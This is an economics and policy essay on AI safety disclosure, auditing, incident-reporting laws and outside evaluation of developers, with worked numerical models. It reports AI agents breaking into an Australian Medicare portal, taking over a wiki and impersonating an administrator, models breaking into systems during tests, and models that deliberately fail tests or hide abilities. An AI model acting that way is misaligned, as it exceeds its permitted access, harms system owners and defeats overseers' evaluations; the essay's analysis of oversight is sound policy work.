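A record of which tests took place is less useful if tests are often inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, by Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, describes a seller who announces good results and stays silent about bad ones. Buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller got a bad result or an inconclusive one. AI developers have many opportunities to do the same. When a model fails to carry out a cyberattack in a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools.

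### When disclosure is costly or helps a rival

A firm may stay silent because disclosing its results is expensive. An AI developer may have to remove instructions that attackers could use, pay outsiders to confirm the findings and answer questions about them. Robert Verrecchia analysed such costs in 1983. In the earlier example, with safety levels between 0 and 1, suppose that every developer has results but disclosing them costs the equivalent of 0.1. If developers below t stay silent, customers value them at t/2. A developer at t is indifferent when t − 0.1 = t/2, so those below 0.2 stay silent. In general, the threshold is twice the cost, and nobody discloses at a cost of 0.5 or more.

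Disclosure may also harm a firm by prompting competitors to react. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it started a project to help defenders fix them. Rivals could also learn from the announcement how good the model was. Ding (2026) notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has said that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

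Ding's model has a developer, a rival and outside defenders. The developer privately knows whether its research is at an advanced stage and whether an evaluation has found hard evidence of a dangerous capability. If there is such evidence, the developer can publish it as a warning, which lets defenders take precautions. The warning proves the danger and contains nothing about the developer's progress, but the rival can still infer something about that progress because it knows that advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. The rival then decides whether to speed up its own research, which would make an accident more likely.

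In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of dangerous findings come from advanced developers. A rival that speeds up gains 10 units if the developer is advanced and nothing if it is not. Once a warning has confirmed the danger, the rival also loses 6 units by speeding up, partly because an accident would hurt it too. It therefore speeds up only if it thinks the developer is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. When the rival speeds up, an advanced developer loses 3 units, because its lead is more valuable, and any other developer loses 1 unit.

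Suppose a warning brings the developer a benefit of 4 units and has a preparation cost that varies between 0 and 12 from case to case. If the rival never reacted, every developer with a cost below 4 would warn. Advanced developers would then send 70 percent of warnings, so the rival would start to react. If it always reacted, advanced developers would warn only when their cost was below 1, and others when it was below 3. Only 44 percent of warnings would then come from advanced developers, so the rival would no longer gain by reacting.

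The equilibrium lies in between, with the rival speeding up after 61 percent of warnings. Advanced developers report 18 percent of their dangerous findings and others report 28 percent, so exactly 60 percent of warnings come from advanced developers and the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not. This is almost the reverse of unravelling, in which the worst firms stay silent, because the developers with the most advanced research are the most likely to keep quiet about a danger. An agency should therefore not take the lack of a public warning as a sign that a developer is behind.

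Part of the 4 units may be a reward from the government or good publicity. In the example, the developer itself gains only 0.75 units from a lower risk of accidents. The table shows what happens as the reward changes. Without any warnings, the chance of an accident would be 3.6 percent.

| Reward for warning | Confidential channel | Dangerous findings reported | Rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
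|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | No | 13% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | No | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | No | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25 | Yes | 32% | 8% | −0.159 |

A small reward makes the world safer by drawing out more warnings, but a large one provokes the rival so often that the extra warnings do more harm than good. An agency could easily miss this shift, because the share of warnings from advanced developers stays at 60 percent in the first three rows. The published warnings therefore look the same even as the race speeds up.

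Warnings are more reassuring when developers get no reward for them. If a developer's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of accidents, it will warn only if the precautions reduce that risk by more than the rival's reaction raises it. Ding points out that this guarantee fails if a warning protects the developer's own users while the faster race endangers other people. When the benefit is this small, there is also a second equilibrium in which nobody warns, because each developer expects the rival to read any warning as proof of a major advance. Ding considers this equilibrium less plausible, since developers that are not advanced have the most to gain from warning.

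In the last row, developers can also use a confidential channel to warn defenders without the rival finding out. This channel reaches fewer defenders, so using it is worth 3.75 units to the developer instead of 4. An advanced developer loses 3 units if the rival reacts to its public warning, so it switches to the confidential channel once the rival reacts to more than 8 percent of public warnings. If the rival reacted more often than that, every advanced developer would report in confidence and the rival would have no reason to react to public warnings. The rival's reaction rate therefore falls from 61 percent to 8 percent, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

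These results assume that the channel never leaks and that the rival can still catch up. If the developer's lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced developers would be more willing to warn. Anthropic also published benchmark results with its April warning, so its rivals did not have to infer its progress from the danger alone. A developer that wants to avoid provoking a race can at least leave such results out.

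### What a developer can prove

Even when a firm has no rivals and disclosure costs nothing, some claims are easier to prove than others. In Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont's 1986 model of partly verifiable claims, what a firm can say without being caught depends on what is true of it.

For example, suppose an agency grades developers' security from 1 to 3, and a developer can exaggerate by one grade undetected. The agency wants to license grades 2 and 3. If it licenses everyone who claims at least a 2, grade-1 developers will claim a 2 and get a licence. If it licenses only those who claim a 3, grade-2 developers will claim a 3 and grade-1 developers cannot, so the agency gets the result it wants. The revelation principle fails here because this result depends on grade-2 developers lying, and no rule that leads every developer to tell the truth can produce it.

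The principle holds again when a firm backs its claims with certificates that it can withhold but not forge. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this structure to AI systems themselves, because a capable system can deliberately fail a test that a less capable one could not pass.

The same asymmetry applies to what developers claim about their models. A developer can prove that its model can break into a well-defended computer by demonstrating it, regardless of the developer's motives or how hard it searched for the ability. If the developer reports that its model cannot do this, the model may lack the ability, but it may also have failed on purpose, or the testers may not have tried very hard.

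The value of a clean test result depends on the quality of the search. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. If the tests would catch a danger 80 percent of the time, a clean result reduces that chance to 17 percent. If they would catch it only 20 percent of the time, the chance is still 44 percent. An agency could measure the detection rate by having outsiders hide known flaws in copies of a model and counting how many the developer's testers find. That would give the agency hard evidence about the search, even though a developer cannot directly show the absence of danger.

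Developers can also choose which tests to report. In one version of Milgrom's model, the seller has more data than the buyer can take in and reports only the most favourable results. The buyer therefore assumes that the unreported results are no better than the worst reported one. The buyer must know how many results there were to make this adjustment.

Suppose each test catches a danger half the time, independently of the others, and the developer shows the agency three clean results. The agency again starts out believing there is a 50 percent chance that the model is dangerous.

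| Tests the developer actually ran | Chance that a dangerous model yields at least three clean results | Chance that the model is dangerous, given three clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 11% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |

Three clean test results are good evidence if the developer ran only three tests, but almost worthless if they were the only clean results out of ten. If developers had to register each test before running it, the agency would know how many tests the results came from. Milgrom suggested that firms whose audience cannot verify how much data they have would be a promising subject, but he did not pursue it.

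Grossman showed that a warranty can protect the buyer when a seller cannot prove quality. Suppose a product is worth $200 to a buyer if it works and $100 if it fails. A good seller's product fails 10 percent of the time and a bad seller's 40 percent. With a warranty that pays $100 after a failure, the buyer gets $200 of value either way and will pay $200. After warranty payments, the good seller keeps $190 on average and the bad seller $160.

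Suppose a seller offers the product for $185 without a warranty. A good seller would earn less this way, so the buyer concludes that the seller is bad and refuses, because a bad seller's product is worth only $160. Both sellers therefore offer the full warranty.

A developer could do something similar by accepting liability for the losses its models cause customers. This would protect the customers, but an agency could not use it to tell which developer was safer, because all of them would offer the same terms. It would work less well where customers can prevent failures themselves, since full compensation would make them less careful. It also would not cover people harmed by the models who are not customers.

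### Whether a developer wants to find out

Grossman's sellers know what they are selling, but AI developers often don't, because an AI model's abilities emerge from training and developers discover them afterwards. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that engineers can usually specify in advance how a nuclear plant or an aircraft might fail, but nobody can do this for general-purpose AI systems that operate in open-ended environments. They also find no consensus on the best way to model AI risk.

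If a developer can learn how dangerous its model is only by testing it, disclosure rules affect whether it runs the test. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability either by disclosing what it knows or by not finding out.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares a duty to disclose with a right to stay silent. Suppose a firm's product costs nothing to make. Customers buy 10 − p − h million units when the price is p dollars and they expect each unit to do them h dollars of harm. The true harm per unit is equally likely to be $0 or $4, and the firm can pay for a test to find out which. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

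| Harm that customers expect | Firm's best price | Profit | Profit plus consumers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| $2 | $4 | 16 | 24 |
| $4 | $3 | 9 | 13.5 |

If firms must disclose test results, an untested firm earns $16 million, because customers expect the average harm of $2. A firm that tests earns either $25 million or $9 million, an average of $17 million, so it will pay at most $1 million for the test. If firms may stay silent and few others test, a firm can hide a bad result and still earn $16 million. Testing then earns it an average of $20.5 million, so it will pay up to $4.5 million for the test. If many firms test, customers expect more harm from a silent firm, so the test is worth even more.

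Suppose the test costs $1.25 million. If firms must disclose their results, no firm tests and customers learn nothing. If firms may stay silent, all of them test, and customers can work out that a silent firm got a bad result. The information raises profit plus consumers' surplus by $1.5 million on average, so society gains $250,000 after paying for the test. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the cost of testing varies between firms and that customers cannot observe a firm's cost. Some silent firms are then untested, so customers miss some bad results, but the extra testing may still make voluntary disclosure the better rule.

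If the test costs $3 million, firms allowed to keep the result private still run it, although the information is worth only $1.5 million to society. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation for this reason, and that sellers should have a duty to disclose. Less testing is therefore a loss only when the test is worth more to society than it costs.

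For frontier AI the test is more likely to be worthwhile, because the developer can repair a discovered flaw before it harms people outside the market. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of a flaw that would do $100 million of harm to outsiders. A thorough test costs $1 million and always finds the flaw, and the repair costs $10 million. Testing and repairing gives society an expected net gain of $17 million. If the developer must disclose and repair any flaw it knows about, testing costs it $1 million plus an expected $2 million for repairs, while not testing costs it nothing.

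Some developers have an idea of how likely a flaw is before they test. Suppose the agency offers a faster review, worth $3 million, to any developer with a clean result. A developer that sees a 5 percent chance of a flaw expects to gain $2.85 million from the offer and to spend $1.5 million on testing and repairs, so it tests. One that sees a 50 percent chance expects to gain $1.5 million and spend $6 million, so it does not. The agency can then treat a decision not to test as a sign that a flaw is more likely. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, by Bar-Gill and Porat, shows that a duty to disclose leads to the best outcome when the buyer and seller start out equally informed, but not when the seller already knows more.

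A more direct remedy is to make the test compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell note that a duty to disclose would do no harm if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate. In the example, a developer that must test before release can no longer save $3 million by staying ignorant. But if the rule accepts a superficial test that costs $100,000 and finds the flaw only one time in ten, the developer will choose that test, because its average cost, including repairs, is $300,000. Compulsory testing therefore corrects the incentive only if the agency can tell the superficial test from the full one.

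The agency also needs to know what to test for. Polinsky and Shavell describe American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and not to test the durability of brake cables. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. An AI agency could write similar rules for known dangers, such as help with a particular kind of cyberattack, but not for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

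Strict liability can give developers a reason to look for risks. If the developer in the example had to pay for the harm, remaining ignorant would cost it $20 million on average, while a thorough test would cost only $3 million. Polinsky and Shavell add that strict liability makes the disclosure rule irrelevant to customers, because they are compensated for any harm. Under a negligence rule, the disclosure rule still matters to customers in their model, because firms take enough care to avoid liability and customers bear the remaining harm. But strict liability encourages testing only if victims can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can afford to pay.

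Where they cannot, an agency with a budget could pay developers for finding flaws. If it paid $20 million for each flaw a developer reports and repairs, the thorough test would bring an average profit of $1 million and the superficial one $100,000, so the developer would choose the thorough test without anyone checking its effort. The agency would have to make sure that developers did not leave flaws in their models to collect the reward. Ding's results also suggest that it should keep the reports confidential, because a large reward for public warnings could speed up the race.

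## Compulsory reports, audits and penalties

An agency that cannot afford to pay developers for reporting flaws can make the reports compulsory, audit some of them and fine developers that lie. Suppose each developer must state whether its model has a serious flaw, and admitting one costs it $4 million in extra safety work. The agency audits 10 percent of the developers that deny having a flaw and fines any it catches lying $50 million. If audits always detect lies, a developer whose model has a serious flaw would save $4 million by lying but expect to pay $5 million in fines, so it tells the truth.

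In general, lying does not pay if

a × d × F > g,

where a is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that an audit exposes the lie, F is the fine and g is the gain from lying. If audits expose only half of all lies, the expected fine in the example falls to $2.5 million. The agency would then have to audit more than 16 percent of the reports.

### Which reports to audit

The agency does not need to audit reports that admit a flaw, because no developer gains by inventing one. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, applied this reasoning to a utility that reports its costs before the regulator sets a price. In the best policy, the regulator audits reports of high costs, which bring the firm a higher price, and orders a refund to customers if actual costs turn out lower than the report implied. For AI developers, the agency would audit reports that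 claim no flaw, because these bring lighter duties. If 30 of 100 developers admit a flaw, auditing 10 percent of the other 70 takes 7 audits instead of 10 and deters lying just as well.

When firms can give more than two answers, the agency should audit the most favourable answers most often. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) focuses on welfare and credit applicants, but its method applies to any report that brings a benefit. Suppose a high-risk developer saves $2 million by reporting medium risk and $6 million by reporting low risk. With a $50 million fine, the agency can remove the gain from lying by auditing 4 percent of medium-risk reports and 12 percent of low-risk reports. If audits are expensive, the agency may do better to tolerate lies from some types of firm.

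An audit can be useful even when it is inaccurate. The utility in the earlier example has a unit cost of $2 or $4, and its customers buy 10 − p million units. If a high-cost report lets it charge $4, a low-cost firm gains $12 million by lying. An audit might indicate low costs 60 percent of the time when costs are low and 40 percent of the time when they are high. When a firm reports high costs, the regulator could fine it $36 million if the audit indicates low costs and pay it $24 million otherwise. An honest high-cost firm then breaks even on average, while a liar expects to lose the $12 million it gained. Armstrong and Sappington show that any informative audit can remove the firm's rent in this way if the firm does not mind risk and there is no limit on the payments. In the example, expected welfare rises from $20 million to the full-information level of $25 million.

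Suppose the law caps the fine at $12 million, and the regulator cuts the reward to $8 million so that an honest firm still breaks even. Lying then costs a low-cost firm only $4 million on average, so the firm keeps some rent. The regulator returns to a price of $6 after a high-cost report, and expected welfare is $22 million.

### Why higher fines may not help

Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that an authority can save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily. The agency in the first example could audit one report in 1,000 and raise the fine to $5 billion, which would keep the expected fine at $5 million. A developer's limited assets limit such fines, as they do damages. Courts also limit them because auditors make mistakes. If 5 percent of audits of honest developers wrongly find them guilty, one honest report in 20,000 would lead to a $5 billion fine. Judges who consider that disproportionate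 may reduce the fine or demand stronger proof, which makes it harder to punish developers that lie.

A higher fine can also lead the agency to audit less. Suppose the agency decides whether to audit after it receives the reports. An audit costs $1 million, and exposing a lie is worth $5 million to the agency, so it audits only if at least one report in five is false. With a $50 million fine and a $4 million gain from lying, developers want to lie only if the chance of an audit is below 8 percent. In equilibrium, the agency audits 8 percent of the reports that deny a flaw, and 20 percent of those reports are false.

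If the fine doubles to $100 million, a 4 percent chance of an audit is enough to make developers indifferent. The agency then audits half as often, and 20 percent of reports are still false. George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989. Cheaper audits would work better in this example, because at $500,000 each the agency would find them worthwhile until only 10 percent of reports were false.

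The result depends on the agency's inability to commit to audits. If it could commit to auditing 5 percent of reports, a $100 million fine would make lying cost an expected $5 million, and nobody would lie. Das and colleagues prove that with commitment, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can only help the agency. But the agency would have to keep paying for audits that never find a false report, and a legislature looking for savings might cancel them.

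### Audits that developers can predict

The deterrence condition assumes that a developer doesn't know which of its reports the agency will check. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates what happens when it does. A firm reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checks every third one. If the firm knows the schedule, it can report honestly in those four rounds and overstate its results by 5 percentage points in the other eight without the auditor ever seeing a discrepancy.

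An auditor that picks dates at random can announce its method in advance, but it must keep the dates secret for the audits to work. If it checks four of 12 rounds at random, a firm that lies in three has about a 25 percent chance of escaping detection, and one that lies in eight has a 1 in 495 chance. An agency could therefore publish its audit rate, which deters lying, without revealing which models or weeks it will examine.

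Firms can also exaggerate without being caught by reporting on small samples. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests, when the true figure is 85 percent. In Burnat and Davidson's test, the auditor allows for sampling error of about 2 points if the report covers 1,000 requests, but about 6 points if it covers 100. A developer that reports on only 100 requests can therefore exaggerate by 5 points in every round, even if the auditor checks every round. Flagging any report that covers fewer than 500 requests prevents this. Another remedy, auditing every round after the first suspicious result, does not work against a firm that behaves well whenever it expects a check. These results come from simulations of a few chosen tactics, so they can show which audit rules are weak but not how often firms exploit them.

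Developers may also change their safety work to suit the audit, as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study an auditor that sees only statistics with random noise added to protect the people in the data. The auditor decides which statistics to measure most accurately and follow up most closely. The developer sees this plan and puts its effort into the areas the auditor will examine most closely.

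In one of their examples, a system can cause three kinds of harm, each at a level of 1 before any safety work. Society considers the first kind three times as important as either of the others. The table shows the harm that remains after the developer responds.

| Auditor's attention | First harm | Second harm | Third harm | Simple total | Total weighted by importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 2.51 | 4.19 |
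| Mostly on the first harm | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.59 | 3.97 |

Concentrating on the most important of the three harms reduces the weighted total by about 5 percent, but the developer neglects the other two and the unweighted total rises. An AI agency that published a detailed test plan would likewise have to accept that developers would neglect everything outside the plan.

### Letting developers report themselves

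An agency can save on investigations by offering developers a smaller penalty if they report their own incidents. Suppose the fine for a serious incident is $50 million and the agency investigates 10 percent of developers each year. A developer that hides an incident expects to pay $5 million. If the agency charges $4.9 million to any developer that reports one, reporting is slightly cheaper. An incident still costs almost $5 million, so developers have nearly the same reason to prevent one.

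*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of self-reporting. First, the agency doesn't need to detect incidents that developers report. Suppose it investigates 10 percent of developers that haven't reported an incident. If 20 of 100 developers have incidents and all 20 report them, the agency investigates 8 of the other 80, instead of 10 of the full 100. Second, developers that report exchange a small chance of a very large fine for a certain, smaller payment, which benefits those that dislike risk. Robert Innes added in 1999 that early reports allow someone to limit the damage, which matters a great deal for software.

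The saving looks modest because the agency must keep investigating developers that report nothing. In the example, all 8 investigations find nothing, but if the agency stopped them, developers could withhold reports without risk of being caught, so they would stop reporting.

Reporting an incident may also cost a developer money through bad publicity or lawsuits. If these costs come to $2 million, the agency has to reduce its charge to just under $3 million. If they exceed $5 million, a developer will stay silent even if the charge is zero, so the agency would need to keep reports confidential, investigate more often or raise the fine for hiding an incident.

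### Incident-reporting laws

California, New York and the European Union have made some AI incident reports compulsory. The table compares California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as amended, and the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
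| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | California's emergency services office | New York's financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
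| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

These maximum penalties differ greatly for a large developer. At its third-quarter rate of $17 billion, Anthropic's annual revenue would be $68 billion, so the EU's maximum of 3 percent would be about $2 billion. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, hiding one incident costs at most $100,000 in expected fines in California but up to $204 million in the EU. A delayed release could easily cost a developer more than $100,000, so California's fine alone gives it little reason to report. The loss of trust after a failed cover-up is probably a stronger reason.

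These duties penalise firms for failing to report an incident but, unlike Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, not for the incident itself. That encourages reporting, but leaves other rules and liability to discourage the incidents. California also exempts the reports from its public-records law, which makes reporting less damaging to the firm.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, which shows where such duties may fall short. The government later released almost 100 pages of correspondence about the break-in, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges it into a timeline.

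OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or patient records.

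The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the incident might have affected three other government systems.

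The email came 83 days after the breach. A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have brought the warning 26 days earlier, and a 15-day deadline 14 days earlier. Neither would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's internal record, which made up most of the delay. A deadline that starts at discovery may also discourage a developer from looking for breaches, just as a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing.

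An agency could deal with this by requiring developers to search their records regularly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates why the quality of the search matters. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and disclosed three cases in which a model had broken into outside systems during tests. It found a fourth case, from January, only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The first scan had missed a set of transcripts that included this case. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further case as serious.

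The American laws probably would not have required anyone to report the Medicare breach in any case. California's definition covers incidents such as deaths or injuries after a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in ways that greatly increase such a risk. New York's amended law follows California's closely. The EU's rules also apply to serious harm, for example to people's health or to critical infrastructure. A leak of some non-public statistics from a portal is unlikely to meet any of these tests.

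Definitions this narrow prevent a flood of trivial reports, but they exclude near misses, which are more common than disasters and offer similar lessons. OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and some of them impersonated an administrator. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. A broader reporting duty could cover any unauthorised entry into someone else's computer, with a short deadline for telling the owner and a longer one for a full report. Each government would also need a staffed contact point so that urgent warnings do not wait in a public inbox.

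### When the auditor depends on the firm

An auditor has its own interests, which makes it a second agent. Suppose a developer hires its auditor, and the contract earns the auditor $2 million a year in profit for five years. An auditor that reports a serious flaw expects to lose the contract and the $10 million. If the agency rechecks 5 percent of audits and a false one costs the auditor $50 million when caught, hiding the flaw costs only $2.5 million on average, so the auditor hides it. If the agency assigns and pays auditors instead, the auditor no longer depends on the developer for work. It could still save, say, $1 million by doing a superficial audit, but the same rechecks are enough to deter that.

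Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested such a change in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made several changes at once:

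- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new arrangements made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

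Plants with the reformed audits then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters made the largest cuts; they risked the most because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. This is strong evidence that honest audits can change firms' behaviour as well as what regulators know. However, the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

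The comparison with AI is closest for tests that a second team can repeat, such as measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests. An open-ended search for unknown dangers produces no such measurement to check. An agency could still test the searchers, or a developer's own testers, by planting flaws and seeing whether they find them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Developers generally choose their own outside evaluators and decide what to show them. METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 is an unusually well-documented case. In August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk from models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The post adds that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed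 eleven-month gap in one of its misuse filters.

Anthropic's case on misalignment rests on four claims listed in the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026): models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, the expected harm from known misalignment is low, severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

METR published its review of this case on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own for the review. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments, none to the conclusions.

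The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause it, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also included examples, omitted from the public one, that led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

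An outsider who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. The review corrected that impression without revealing the examples, which is useful if publishing them would help an attacker. But Jurkovic and colleagues could assess only what Anthropic had chosen to write down, so they too could have missed an error in the internal report or an incident that Anthropic had overlooked.

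Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to broader access. On 15 October it announced that it would give six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and almost as much freedom to use its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

On 5 November, METR published two reports based on high levels of access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

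In the other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could still remove evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

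METR's criticism is evidence against the idea that an evaluator chosen by the developer will approve whatever it sees. Still, the arrangement lacks the main features of the Gujarat reform. Anthropic chose the evaluator and could decline to renew its access, and no second team rechecked the results. Access can be as valuable to an evaluator as a fee, since without it there is little to evaluate. The public also cannot tell how a less outspoken evaluator would have behaved, or what an evaluator would find at a developer that never invited one in.

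An agency could give evaluators access as deep as METR's but change who controls it. The agency would draw the evaluator at random from an approved list and receive the full report in confidence. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors would then not justify hiding evidence from the agency. But so few organisations can do this work that the list might currently have only two or three names.

### Licensed private regulators

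Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a way to create more such organisations. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards leave choices about public values to people whom voters cannot hold to account. Under their proposal, a government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the system would regulate.

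Like a public regulator, a private one could write rules, inspect its clients and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark also expect competition to lead to better tools. For example, a regulator for banks might build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. The regulator could seek licences in many countries and adjust its service to the outcomes each government requires, which might be easier than getting governments to agree on one set of rules.

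Private regulators may compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Suppose one private regulator requires $10 million of safety work and another requires only $4 million, and both charge the same fee. Developers will choose the second unless the government finds out and withdraws that regulator's licence. Hadfield and Clark therefore want governments to audit private regulators against the required outcomes.

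Whether that works depends on how often the harm occurs. If a lenient regulator lets through fraud in 2 percent of transactions and a strict one in 1 percent, the difference will be obvious in a sample of 100,000 transactions, which will contain about 2,000 frauds under the lenient regulator and 1,000 under the strict one. Rare catastrophes are harder to learn from. If each regulator has ten clients, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent for each client of the lenient regulator and 0.1 percent for each client of the strict one, the lenient regulator has a 61 percent chance of five years without a catastrophe, compared with 95 percent for the strict one. If the government initially thought a regulator equally likely to be lenient or strict, five clean years would only reduce the chance that it is lenient to 39 percent.

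For catastrophic risks, then, the government has to inspect the regulators' work directly, for example by repeating some of their tests. It still needs technical experts, though perhaps fewer than if it regulated every developer itself. *Optimal Regulation of Auditing* (Immordino and Pagano, 2005) reaches a related conclusion about ordinary auditors: when nobody can observe the quality of an audit and enforcement is expensive, the best achievable standard is lower than the ideal one.

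*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary alternative in which developers that accept oversight by an authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but their failure would matter more because a developer that found a lenient body would get legal protection as well as light oversight. One way to discourage this would be to end the protection of all a body's clients when the government withdraws the body's authorisation. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a body known for leniency, if they expected the government to act before an accident and not only after one.

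## Approval and staged release when the developer knows more

A government can withdraw a company's authorisation without spending public money. Permission to sell a frontier model may be worth billions of dollars to its developer, far more than an agency could offer as a subsidy. An agency can also make permission depend on evidence such as test results, which will differ among developers who could all give the same answer to an unchecked questionnaire.

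### A limited release as an experiment

Some harms appear only when many people use a model, so an agency may have to decide before the evidence exists. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study limited release as a way to produce that evidence. Their developer can sell to some or all of the population in a first period. Everyone then sees what the release revealed, and the developer can expand or withdraw in a second period. The chance that a release to μ users reveals how harmful the model is equals

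π(μ) = (μ/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users that makes an informative result certain and α is between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, the earliest users add the most to the chance of learning something.

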